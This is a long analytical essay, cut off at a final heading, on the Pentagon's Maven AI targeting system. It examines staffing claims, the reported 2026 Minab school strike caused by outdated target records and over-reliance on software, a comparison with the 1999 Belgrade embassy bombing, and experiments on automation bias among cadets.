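The most famous claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed people involved and watched one exercise. She wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, had matched the 2003 cell's performance on urgent targets, whereas the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

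That wording doesn't specify what the 2,000 did. The 2003 cell used both human and electronic intelligence and was part of an air operations centre on the Arabian Peninsula, according to Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. An earlier U.S. Air Force caption, *CAOC nerve center for air operations*, lists missile defence and search and rescue among such a centre's other duties. The 2,000 may include everyone who worked at the centre, in which case many of them had little to do with targeting, but Probasco gives no breakdown.

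The figure of 20 may also leave people out. It covers the targeting cell, but at least 21 companies helped develop the software, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers during exercises. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 of the original 2,000 people worked on targeting and Maven's cell relied on 180 people outside it, the ratio would be 5 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. That would still be a large reduction in staff, but nobody has published the real numbers.

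The study also doesn't define "performance" in detail. Scarlet Dragon exercises end with units firing live ammunition at practice targets. This is a reasonable test of whether 20 people can find a target and get an order to a gun quickly, but a weaker test of whether they would notice a family in a building, unless the organisers included such cases. The study doesn't report whether they did.

No published account describes what the other 1,980 people checked. Much of their work was probably retyping and moving data, and cutting that work also reduces typing errors. But someone who copies a detection from one system to another has to look at it, and may ask why the coordinates fall on a clinic. The corps's soldiers kept some of this scepticism, and turned off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had fallen.

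Army leaders want Maven to help a unit make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A staff of 20 could spend an average of 72 seconds of one person's time on each decision, while a staff of 2,000 could spend two hours. Even if nine-tenths of the larger staff did only clerical work, the rest could spend 12 minutes on each decision, ten times as long as the smaller staff.

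### Ammunition and the 72-hour air plan

*Beyond Targeting* argues that similar savings are available in other military work. It proposes two tools that do not yet exist as complete systems, one to resupply artillery with ammunition and one to plan air operations.

Faster targeting makes resupply more urgent, because guns that fire sooner also run out of ammunition sooner. Artillery units now report their stocks and expected needs for the next three days, but these reports are reputed to be incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already contains the planned targets. If it also had data on stocks, lorries and road conditions, it could keep a draft ammunition order up to date for a commander to approve. Supply would then depend directly on the target list. If the list contained a mistaken target, the ammunition to attack it could arrive on time, removing one practical reason for delay.

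The second tool would speed up the 72-hour cycle that produces each day's air missions.

| Stage | Hours before the day of flying | What the software would do |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and nominating targets | 60 to 36 | Keep one current list and all the evidence behind it |
| Choosing weapons | 48 to 18, together with allocation | Gather data on weapons, aircraft and crews, while people choose |
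| Allocating aircraft | 48 to 18, together with choosing weapons | Propose a complete schedule |
| Writing the orders | 18 to 12 | Fill in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times |

Planners currently lock the target list 36 hours before the flying day. Adding a target later means taking aircraft from another mission, which changes the tanker plan and so affects still more missions. In 2003 this repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, one of whom saw that frustration first-hand, expect software to produce a new schedule in minutes. They think allocation, including human review, might take a few hours instead of 12 to 18, and they also expect fewer copying errors and smaller staffs.

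The report compares the scheduling problem to the one that FedEx, UPS and Amazon solve. The comparison is mathematically sound, since both problems involve moving items to many destinations with limited vehicles. But a strike on the wrong target can't be reversed the way a wrong delivery can. The first stage in the report's table is also targeting, despite the report's title, so a tool for the whole cycle would help decide which targets go on the list as well as which aircraft fly to them.

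They see data as the main obstacle. They give the example of a mission that needs a missile only specially qualified pilots may use. The software finds two suitable jets and two available pilots, but someone has to phone the squadron to ask whether the pilots are qualified. Adding qualification records to the database would make the call unnecessary, but the squadron would lose a chance to mention other problems with the mission.

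The report takes such risks seriously. It warns that officers may think less critically, trust the software too much and face pressure to cut the time and people available for difficult judgements. To limit these dangers, it recommends:

- giving language models narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of documents that allies may see;
- designing screens that discourage uncritical acceptance;
- training and certifying operators;
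- testing the software continuously, and retraining both the software and its users;
- changing staff procedures so that it remains clear who validates what.

These measures are sensible, but most leave the hardest question to commanders. The report says that time saved on ammunition planning could go to either faster reactions or more review, but it doesn't propose a minimum amount of review or a limit on staff cuts. Commanders will probably need such a rule to resist the pressure the report describes, since smaller staffs and faster cycles are among the main benefits it promises.

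In its March 2026 memo making Maven a permanent programme, the Pentagon promised rigorous testing and clear accountability, according to ArcaMax. Testing needs staff, but the same month the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had halved the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office and closed its centre for protecting civilians, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

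### What a summary can lose

Terrill reports that, according to defence officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading all of it once would take 12,500 people, each reading a page a minute for eight hours. Commanders therefore have to rely on selections and summaries, and language models are increasingly able to write the summaries.

Suppose an intelligence report reads, "In March 2024 a single source of unknown reliability said the building may hold rockets." A model that has to fit this into one line might write "Building holds rockets", leaving out the date, the source and the word "may". A reviewer checking for made-up details would find none, because every word of the summary has a basis in the report. The risk of losing details grows if someone later turns the summary into a briefing slide and the slide into a database label. If the summary, the slide and the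 label each have a 90 percent chance of preserving the date from the step before, the date reaches the label only about 73 percent of the time.

There is good evidence that language models have made this kind of mistake when summarising scientific research. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated findings more broadly than the originals did, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. Today's models are much more capable than those of early 2025 and may be more careful. Public accounts of Maven include no comparable test on intelligence reports.

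The claim about staffing also lost its qualification. In 2024 Probasco wrote that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff. In 2026 *Beyond Targeting* made the stronger claim that the work "had required" 2,000 people, but offered no new count to support it.

Human intermediaries can ask where a claim came from, but the military plans to remove some of them from the process. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, as head of the agency that produced Maven's computer-vision models, said that by June 2026 the system would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware. He added that "no human hands" would take part in preparing or distributing it. Little can get lost if this intelligence contains only an object's type, position and time. But Whitworth also said he wanted to use the method "for everything, not just targeting", which would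 presumably include reports whose meaning depends on their caveats.

Without a machine's summary, a report often goes unread. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his forces left a lot of information "on the floor" because they had too few analysts (Task & Purpose, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*). Even a summary without a date may lead an officer to a warning that he would otherwise have missed. A simple design could prevent much of the loss of detail by storing each claim's date, source and reliability in separate fields and displaying them beside the summary, whatever the model wrote. An officer would then see "March 2024, one source, reliability unknown" next to "Building holds rockets".

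### The final decision

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI cuts work that took hours or days to seconds. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. No public account of Maven contradicts Cooper's claim that people approve the strikes.

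But the claim that a human makes the final decision covers a wide range of practices. At one end, an officer spends an afternoon on the evidence for a single target. At the other, according to Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, parts of Palantir's software can be automated until a person only approves a target and the system connects sensor to weapon. In trials, soldiers approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet. A soldier with a tablet depends far more than the officer on what the software displays.

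The pace of the Iran campaign doesn't show which practice was more common. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, or one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days. But several commanders can approve strikes at the same time, and staff had probably prepared many of the files long before the war. A quick approval can be reasonable if someone has recently examined the target carefully. If the last careful examination was years ago, the officer needs to know that before approving the attack and have enough time to order another.

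## The Minab school strike: an outdated record that passed every check

Before midday on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. About ten years earlier, the site had been a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and American military databases still listed it as one.

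The Pentagon investigated the strike but had not published its findings by late October. Outsiders therefore know the American side mainly from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters, especially at Bloomberg. Information about the school itself comes from satellite images, Iranian statements and the report of a United Nations fact-finding mission.

### The school beside the naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood fewer than 100 yards from an IRGC naval installation. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, which show that the building was inside the naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Just Security notes that the same block still contains buildings used by the IRGC navy, which are lawful targets. American planners therefore had good reason to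 list the compound, but they were wrong about one building on its edge.

The change was easy to see from above. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the Chinese broadcaster CCTV's summary of an American news report of 19 September. Reuters (2026) also found archived copies of the school's official website.

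| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall separates the building from the naval compound | Satellite images |
| 2018 | Images show painted walls and a football pitch | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in a tool not connected to the main database | Anonymous officials |
| 2019–2026 | Staff check the site repeatedly and leave the database entry as it is | Anonymous officials |
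| By February 2026 | The Maven Smart System includes the site among those recommended for the first day | Anonymous officials |
| By 28 February 2026 | Someone approves the attack | Inference, since nobody has described the approval |
| 28 February 2026 | Cruise missiles hit the school | UN mission, video and photographs |

The missiles were Tomahawks, which neither Iran nor Israel has, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. Israel told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. That leaves the United States as the only plausible attacker, even without relying on the anonymous officials.

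### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 150 to nearly 200. Amnesty International (2026) lists the early Iranian figures, which were inconsistent. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency announced "at least 110" dead schoolchildren, but it listed 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120. It also counted 26 teachers and four parents, bringing the total to 150. Iran's ambassador in Geneva later said that 150 students had died, so he may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

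American outlets published higher totals, including at least 175 in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). Later counts are lower and more detailed. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's toll of 156, although the listed categories add up to 155. The UN mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

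| Source | Total killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's judiciary, 3 March | 150, adding up its categories | 120, adding boys and girls |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Amnesty International | 168 | Photographs of 119 published on 7 March |
| The Intercept, 11 March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Information cited in a UN letter, July | At least 168 | Not given |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
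| UN mission, September | 157 | 123 |

The last two figures are probably the most reliable, because they came after officials had had time to identify the dead and they differ by only one. But they may not be independent, since the UN investigators could not enter Iran.

### An analyst's note in an unconnected tool

In June 2026 Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, reported for Bloomberg that the American military had recorded the change years before the strike. *Обо всем знали* (2026), InoSMI's Russian translation of her article, describes how an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed that the naval site now contained a school. The analyst noted this in a digital intelligence system, in 2019 according to one source. But nobody had linked that system to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the information never reached commanders.

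The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one person the building looked like a school, and that targeting staff used images nobody had updated for seven years. The written note makes the failure worse because someone with access to the right system could find it by searching, whereas a remark to a colleague is easily forgotten.

Staff also checked the site many times after 2019 without correcting the entry. In the essay *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the commentator Dolos guesses how this could happen. Analysts probably gave the whole compound one number in the database, and planners probably put an aim point on the building that later became the school, as part of a contingency plan for war with Iran. Staff would then have reviewed the unused plan at routine conferences and whenever there was a crisis. A reviewer who compares such a plan with the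 database will find that they agree, because the plan was based on the database. To discover the school, the reviewer would have to look at a recent photograph or search for the place by name.

The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff update it by hand. Manson's sources told her that at least two systems that analysts use to annotate images have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some entries for low-priority places, such as Syria, were 10 to 20 years out of date, and staff worked double shifts and weekends to correct them. The Minab site was probably a low priority too. According to The New York Times (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the target data, had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than to Iran's navy.

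Updating records by hand is very slow. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to refresh several thousand old targets there, even with new satellite images. At a rate of 3,000 a year, refreshing 13,000 targets, the number American forces hit in Iran, would take more than four years. The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with MARS, a more automated system that will use machine learning, but the project is years late.

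### What the Pentagon has admitted

The Pentagon's inquiry began in March, and its preliminary findings leaked within days. Two officials told The Intercept that the United States had carried out the attack. According to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, a person familiar with the findings said Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Two sources told Reuters much the same. These accounts support one another, though some of the outlets may have spoken to the same people.

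Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The report reached his headquarters in April and was still under review there in June, according to Manson. Bringing in an outsider makes the inquiry more credible, but the command under investigation still controlled the review.

Officials have conceded very little on the record. In May, Cooper told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In June, President Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made", but he also said he believed the United States was not involved. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

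In October Jason Crow, a Democratic congressman, asked for a publication date. Bloomberg reported two days later that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the November elections. CNN had also reported a delay to an intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

### What the UN mission found

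The UN mission published its report in September. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that the report drew on 73 witness interviews, satellite images, video, photographs and expert information. Only some of the interviews can be about Minab, because much of the report concerns Iran's killing of protesters. The mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply.

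The UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces hit the school and that the attack was a war crime. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school clearly identifiable and found no sign that anyone was using it for military purposes. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike.

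Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base hit the school by accident. This fits the leaks, since a wrong label would send an accurate missile to the wrong building. But Anzalone's statement that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school could mislead. The mission concluded that American forces were reckless because they aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. Recklessness is more serious than negligence, but it does not require anyone to have known that children were inside.

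One of the mission's findings doesn't quite fit the explanation that a database entry was forgotten. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. Both explanations could be true. If an informant placed a commander "at the naval compound", staff using the old label might have looked for him in a building that was no longer part of it. But if the commander was the main reason for the attack, staff had recent intelligence as well as an old plan, and therefore a new reason to look at the building.

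The mission had no access to American officials, so its findings are better evidence of what happened to the school than of what planners believed. The anonymous officials were closer to the planners, but some may have wanted to shift blame to another agency.

### Maven's recommendation

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the two central failures known in the summer were the missed note and the unconnected systems. By September, investigators had also concluded that some people at Central Command relied too heavily on the AI program Maven. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school site for attack on the first day.

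"Recommended" could mean two different things. Maven might have only displayed a target that people had put into a war plan years earlier, in which case a printed list would have contained the school too. Or it might have searched the database and ranked the site high enough to be struck on the first day, in which case the software affected when the attack took place and perhaps whether it did. Pentagon officials say Maven does not independently select or remove targets, but that is compatible with either meaning.

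The strike came in the morning, when children were at school. At night, the building would probably have been empty. Planners who believed they were attacking a naval facility had no reason to consider school hours, so the old label may have affected the timing of the strike as well as the choice of target.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command and later the CIA, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack. But this was his own assessment, and it does not establish what that person could see. An officer who saw only the label and the coordinates would have had very little chance of discovering the school.

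The New York Times reported in March that investigators were also examining whether AI models or data-processing programs had caused the mistake. It added that the language model Claude helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. No public finding links Claude to this site.

### Who was supposed to notice?

Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. Palantir may be right about its contract, but staff who believed otherwise may still have relied on Maven to catch errors. This would be the less obvious form of automation bias, in which people take the absence of a warning as evidence that the data is sound. The reports don't give the number of staff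 who made this assumption or establish whether any of them handled the school.

CNN's sources describe a different failure. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's target-development platform did have alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike.

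This account and the September reports seem to conflict over whether staff ignored warnings or waited for them, but both could be true if different people were using different programs. Officials who developed the targets could have dismissed the alerts, and colleagues who later opened the finished list in Maven would then have seen no warning, just as they would for a target that someone had checked. This is only a possible explanation, but an easy safeguard would be to show every later user which alerts someone had overridden, when and why.

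### The specialists who did not assess the site

Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school before the attack, and Bloomberg connected their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched the specialists' programme in 2022 to require deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) adds that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

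The cuts could have made checking targets for civilians much slower. As a rough calculation, if one specialist can check 20 targets a day, at about 24 minutes each, a team of ten could check 1,000 in five days, while one person would need 50 working days. The team may never have been meant to check every target, and some buildings would take far longer than 24 minutes. But the school had a football pitch and a website, so a specialist might have identified it quickly.

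These specialists would also have started by mapping Minab's civilians, beginning with homes, clinics and schools. An analyst reviewing a naval facility asks instead whether the navy still uses it, and boats at the nearby pier might seem to show that it does. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. They were speaking of American operations in general, but the argument seems especially strong for Minab.

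### The embassy in Belgrade

Many people who know the American targeting system think AI had little to do with the strike. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists before a war. Semafor says AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a human-led process. Dolos also thinks the military much more likely made the mistake without AI.

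A famous example of the old way occurred on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had been trying to locate the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency, which was a few hundred metres away. According to Samaa TV, outdated maps and flawed intelligence misled the CIA. By the American government's account, an officer had estimated the headquarters' position from street addresses. The embassy had moved to that part of the city in 1996, but American maps and databases still showed it at its old address.

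Several offices then reviewed the target, but their databases listed the embassy at the same outdated address, so they saw no conflict. An intelligence officer who doubted that the building was the right one telephoned colleagues before the attack, but the call did not prevent it. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance was "one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin", TRT World reports.

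The Belgrade case involved no machine learning but closely resembles Minab. In both, people repeatedly reviewed the target against a record that was wrong, and someone who had noticed a problem failed to reach the people who could act on it. Belgrade also shows that such errors can happen without haste. The target was the only one the CIA nominated in that war, so a long queue of other nominations can hardly explain the mistake.

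This supports Semafor's sources on one important point. If outdated records and disconnected systems were enough to cause the Belgrade bombing, they could have caused the Minab strike without Maven. But Maven may still have made the strike more likely, by speeding up targeting or by leading people to assume the software would catch mistakes.

AI software that compared new images with old ones would have been more likely to catch the Minab mistake than the Belgrade one. In Minab the Americans had the right place but an old description of it, and the painted walls and football pitch were visible from space, so the software would have had a good chance of noticing that something had changed. In Belgrade they had the wrong location for the agency they meant to strike, and the software would probably not have recognised the embassy, which looked much like any other office building from above.

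### How AI could have made the strike more likely

According to Bloomberg, Maven cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes. The reports don't say whether any of the saved time was spent reading the file, which might have led someone to question why a site listed as a naval facility had a football pitch.

The number of targets seems more important. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, at least 1,000 of them on the first day. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that staff added hundreds of locations to possible target lists in the weeks before the war, though it is unclear whether the school was among them. A larger campaign gives reviewers more work and includes more lower-priority targets, whose records analysts have had less reason to keep up to date.

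To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a military has 100 high-priority targets, whose carefully kept records have an error rate of one in 1,000, and 900 lesser targets, whose records have an error rate of one in 100.

| Targets attacked | Expected wrong targets |
|---|---|
| The 100 high-priority targets | 0.1 |
| All 1,000 | 9.1 |

Attacking ten times as many targets produces about 90 times as many mistakes, even though each record is as accurate as before. A naval site in a small southern city may well have belonged to the second group. If planners without AI had been able to prepare only 100 attacks for the first day, they might never have reached it.

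That argument has limits, because air forces attacked enormous numbers of targets long before they had AI, and commanders decide how many to attack. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), places the responsibility with them. He says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

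Misplaced expectation is the contribution with the most direct evidence, since it is reportedly among the investigators' conclusions. It has no equivalent in the 1999 Belgrade bombing, where the reviewers trusted their databases but had no reason to think a program was checking the databases for them.

### What Central Command has changed

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The program can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts determine whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity and follow stricter procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

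| What went wrong | Reported change | Would it have helped at Minab? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 note was in an unconnected tool | Maven flags inconsistencies | Only if Maven can read that tool |
| The main database had an old label | None, because Maven cannot correct it | No |
| Targeting staff used old images | Stricter refreshing of planned targets | Probably, if it requires a new image |
| Staff missed public evidence of the school | More open-source intelligence | Probably |
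| Officials ignored alerts about old data | More kinds of alert | Only if someone has to act on them |
| Specialists did not assess the site | An AI assistant, developed separately | Uncertain |

Using public information is perhaps the most promising change, because such information comes from outside military records. A school's website still identifies it as a school when nobody has updated MIDB. Checking public sources would also have helped in Belgrade, where the embassy's new address was openly available.

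The weakest point is the main database. If an analyst using Maven discovers that a building is now a school, Maven cannot correct the authoritative record, so a person still has to do it. Until then, anyone who consults the database without Maven will see the old label, much as commanders in February saw the label without the analyst's note. MARS might eventually solve this. In April the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine to instruct staff to share standardised intelligence and not to rely on local databases, but that change does not itself connect the databases.

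Officials reportedly ignored the earlier alerts to save time, and more alerts could also make that problem worse. Suppose the improved program examines 1,000 planned targets and flags 200, of which ten are really civilian. Checking each of the 200 for half an hour would take 100 hours, or about one day for a dozen people. That is little work for avoiding ten attacks like Minab, but officials trying to save time might still skip it. Nobody has reported a rule that stops a strike until someone has resolved the alert.

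Staff may also trust the 800 unflagged targets more than they should. Before the strike, some of them believed Maven would catch outdated intelligence, but it apparently did not. That belief is now closer to the truth, which makes it more tempting to rely on. If the program misses one civilian building in ten, an unflagged target is less likely to be civilian than before, but a person still needs to look at it. Palantir and the Pentagon could help by telling users the miss rate. They could measure it by adding known schools and clinics, falsely labeled as military, to a test list.

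Some of the protection requires no AI. Targeting staff reportedly used images that were seven years old, and any program that stores the date of an image can calculate its age. The program could block the scheduling of any fixed target whose latest image is more than, say, six months old until a named officer has examined a new one. A commander who needed to attack sooner could override the block, but would have to sign for the override.

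That work would require staff, and Central Command has fewer of the relevant people than it did in 2024. NPR reported at the end of August that the Pentagon was exploring a partial restoration of its civilian-protection programme.

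## Experiments on people who check machine advice

People who check a machine's advice can accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right, and both mistakes have killed people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which the Patriot missile's identification system failed, crews kept to its automatic settings, and three people died. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite mistake aboard the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's computer had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the answer.

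Testimony from recent wars is mostly about people accepting bad advice from machines. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, and an Israeli officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. But outsiders can't tell from testimony how often reviewers miss an error, because they don't know how many errors there were. Researchers running an experiment know the right answers, so they can count the errors that reviewers miss.

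### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people who had done the same task in 2022. These people were aged 25 or under, had attended university, and came from nine countries, including the United States.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most of these rounds, after they answered, they received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. In some rounds, the researchers told participants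 that their team could not be reached, and the first answer stood.

The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so an adviser they called extensively tested and one they said was still being tested were both wrong about half the time.

| Result | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
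| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the comparison group, and the gap is too large to be chance. Kahn and colleagues also give lower rates of changing answers for what seems to be the same measure, 6.5 percent for cadets and 11.6 percent for the comparison group. The comparison group changed its answers much more often on either set of figures.

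Participants changed their answers about as often with AI advice as with human advice. Cadets did so in 6.5 percent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice, while the comparison group did so in 12.1 percent with AI advice and 11.1 percent with human advice. Neither difference is statistically significant. On this evidence, much of what people call automation bias may be a willingness to take advice from any source, human or machine.

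Cadets responded to the adviser's credentials. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was not. The comparison group changed its answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be if the descriptions were informative, but in this experiment they were not, so the cadets gained nothing by relying on them. The same habit would help officers who were given honest test results, but would lead them to trust a system too much if a contractor had exaggerated the results.

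### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets scored about twice as high on AI knowledge and were more enthusiastic about AI, yet they were less inclined to believe that it is more accurate than people. But once the researchers accounted for whether participants were West Point cadets, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

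The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets had three more years to encounter unreliable chatbots, were mostly men, and came from one selective institution. Fewer than half of those invited took part.

The cadets were also much better at the task. The comparison group scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. On the other hand, wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right, so the cadets probably had more chances to be misled. A cleaner test of training would randomly assign half of a group of cadets to take an AI course first, then test everyone before the other half took it.

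Horowitz and Kahn's earlier experiment used the same task with 9,000 adults in those nine countries. They expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they would know enough to feel competent but not enough to see its limits. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those in the middle, and 16 percent for those with the most.

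The curve fits their theory, but it is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks because it combines good changes of answer with bad ones. Changing an answer is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. At the expert end, only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the 16 percent figure depends heavily on the statistical model. More encouragingly, among people who had done badly in practice, accurate use of the advice rose with AI background, from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

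Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect scores. Participants followed a well-tested human analyst about 24 percent of the time, regardless of their own practice scores. When advisers were still undergoing testing, participants preferred the AI to the human. These effects are modest. Describing the AI as extensively tested also had a small effect, raising the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points.

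### How much good advice did people reject?

Kahn and colleagues predicted that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public, but found no difference. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. If so, the main danger in a headquarters would be officers ignoring useful warnings.

But the aversion figure probably includes rounds in which a cadet correctly said "enemy", the AI agreed, and the cadet sensibly kept the answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The percentages are based on 516, nearly all of them, so they don't seem to exclude rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

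A rough reconstruction shows how much this could matter. If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, it was right in 258. If cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, about 199 of those 258 needed no correction and 59 did. Kahn and colleagues count 229 cases of aversion. Subtracting the 199 would leave about 30 real refusals, or roughly half of the 59. The same calculation for the comparison group gives about 80 percent.

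On those assumptions, the cadets were considerably better at accepting corrections, and the finding of no difference hides this advantage. But the estimate depends heavily on how often the cadets' first answers were right. They refused only a quarter of corrections if that figure was 85 percent, but about two-thirds if it was 65 percent. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer. They could largely settle the matter by reporting results for only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant.

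### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting tool

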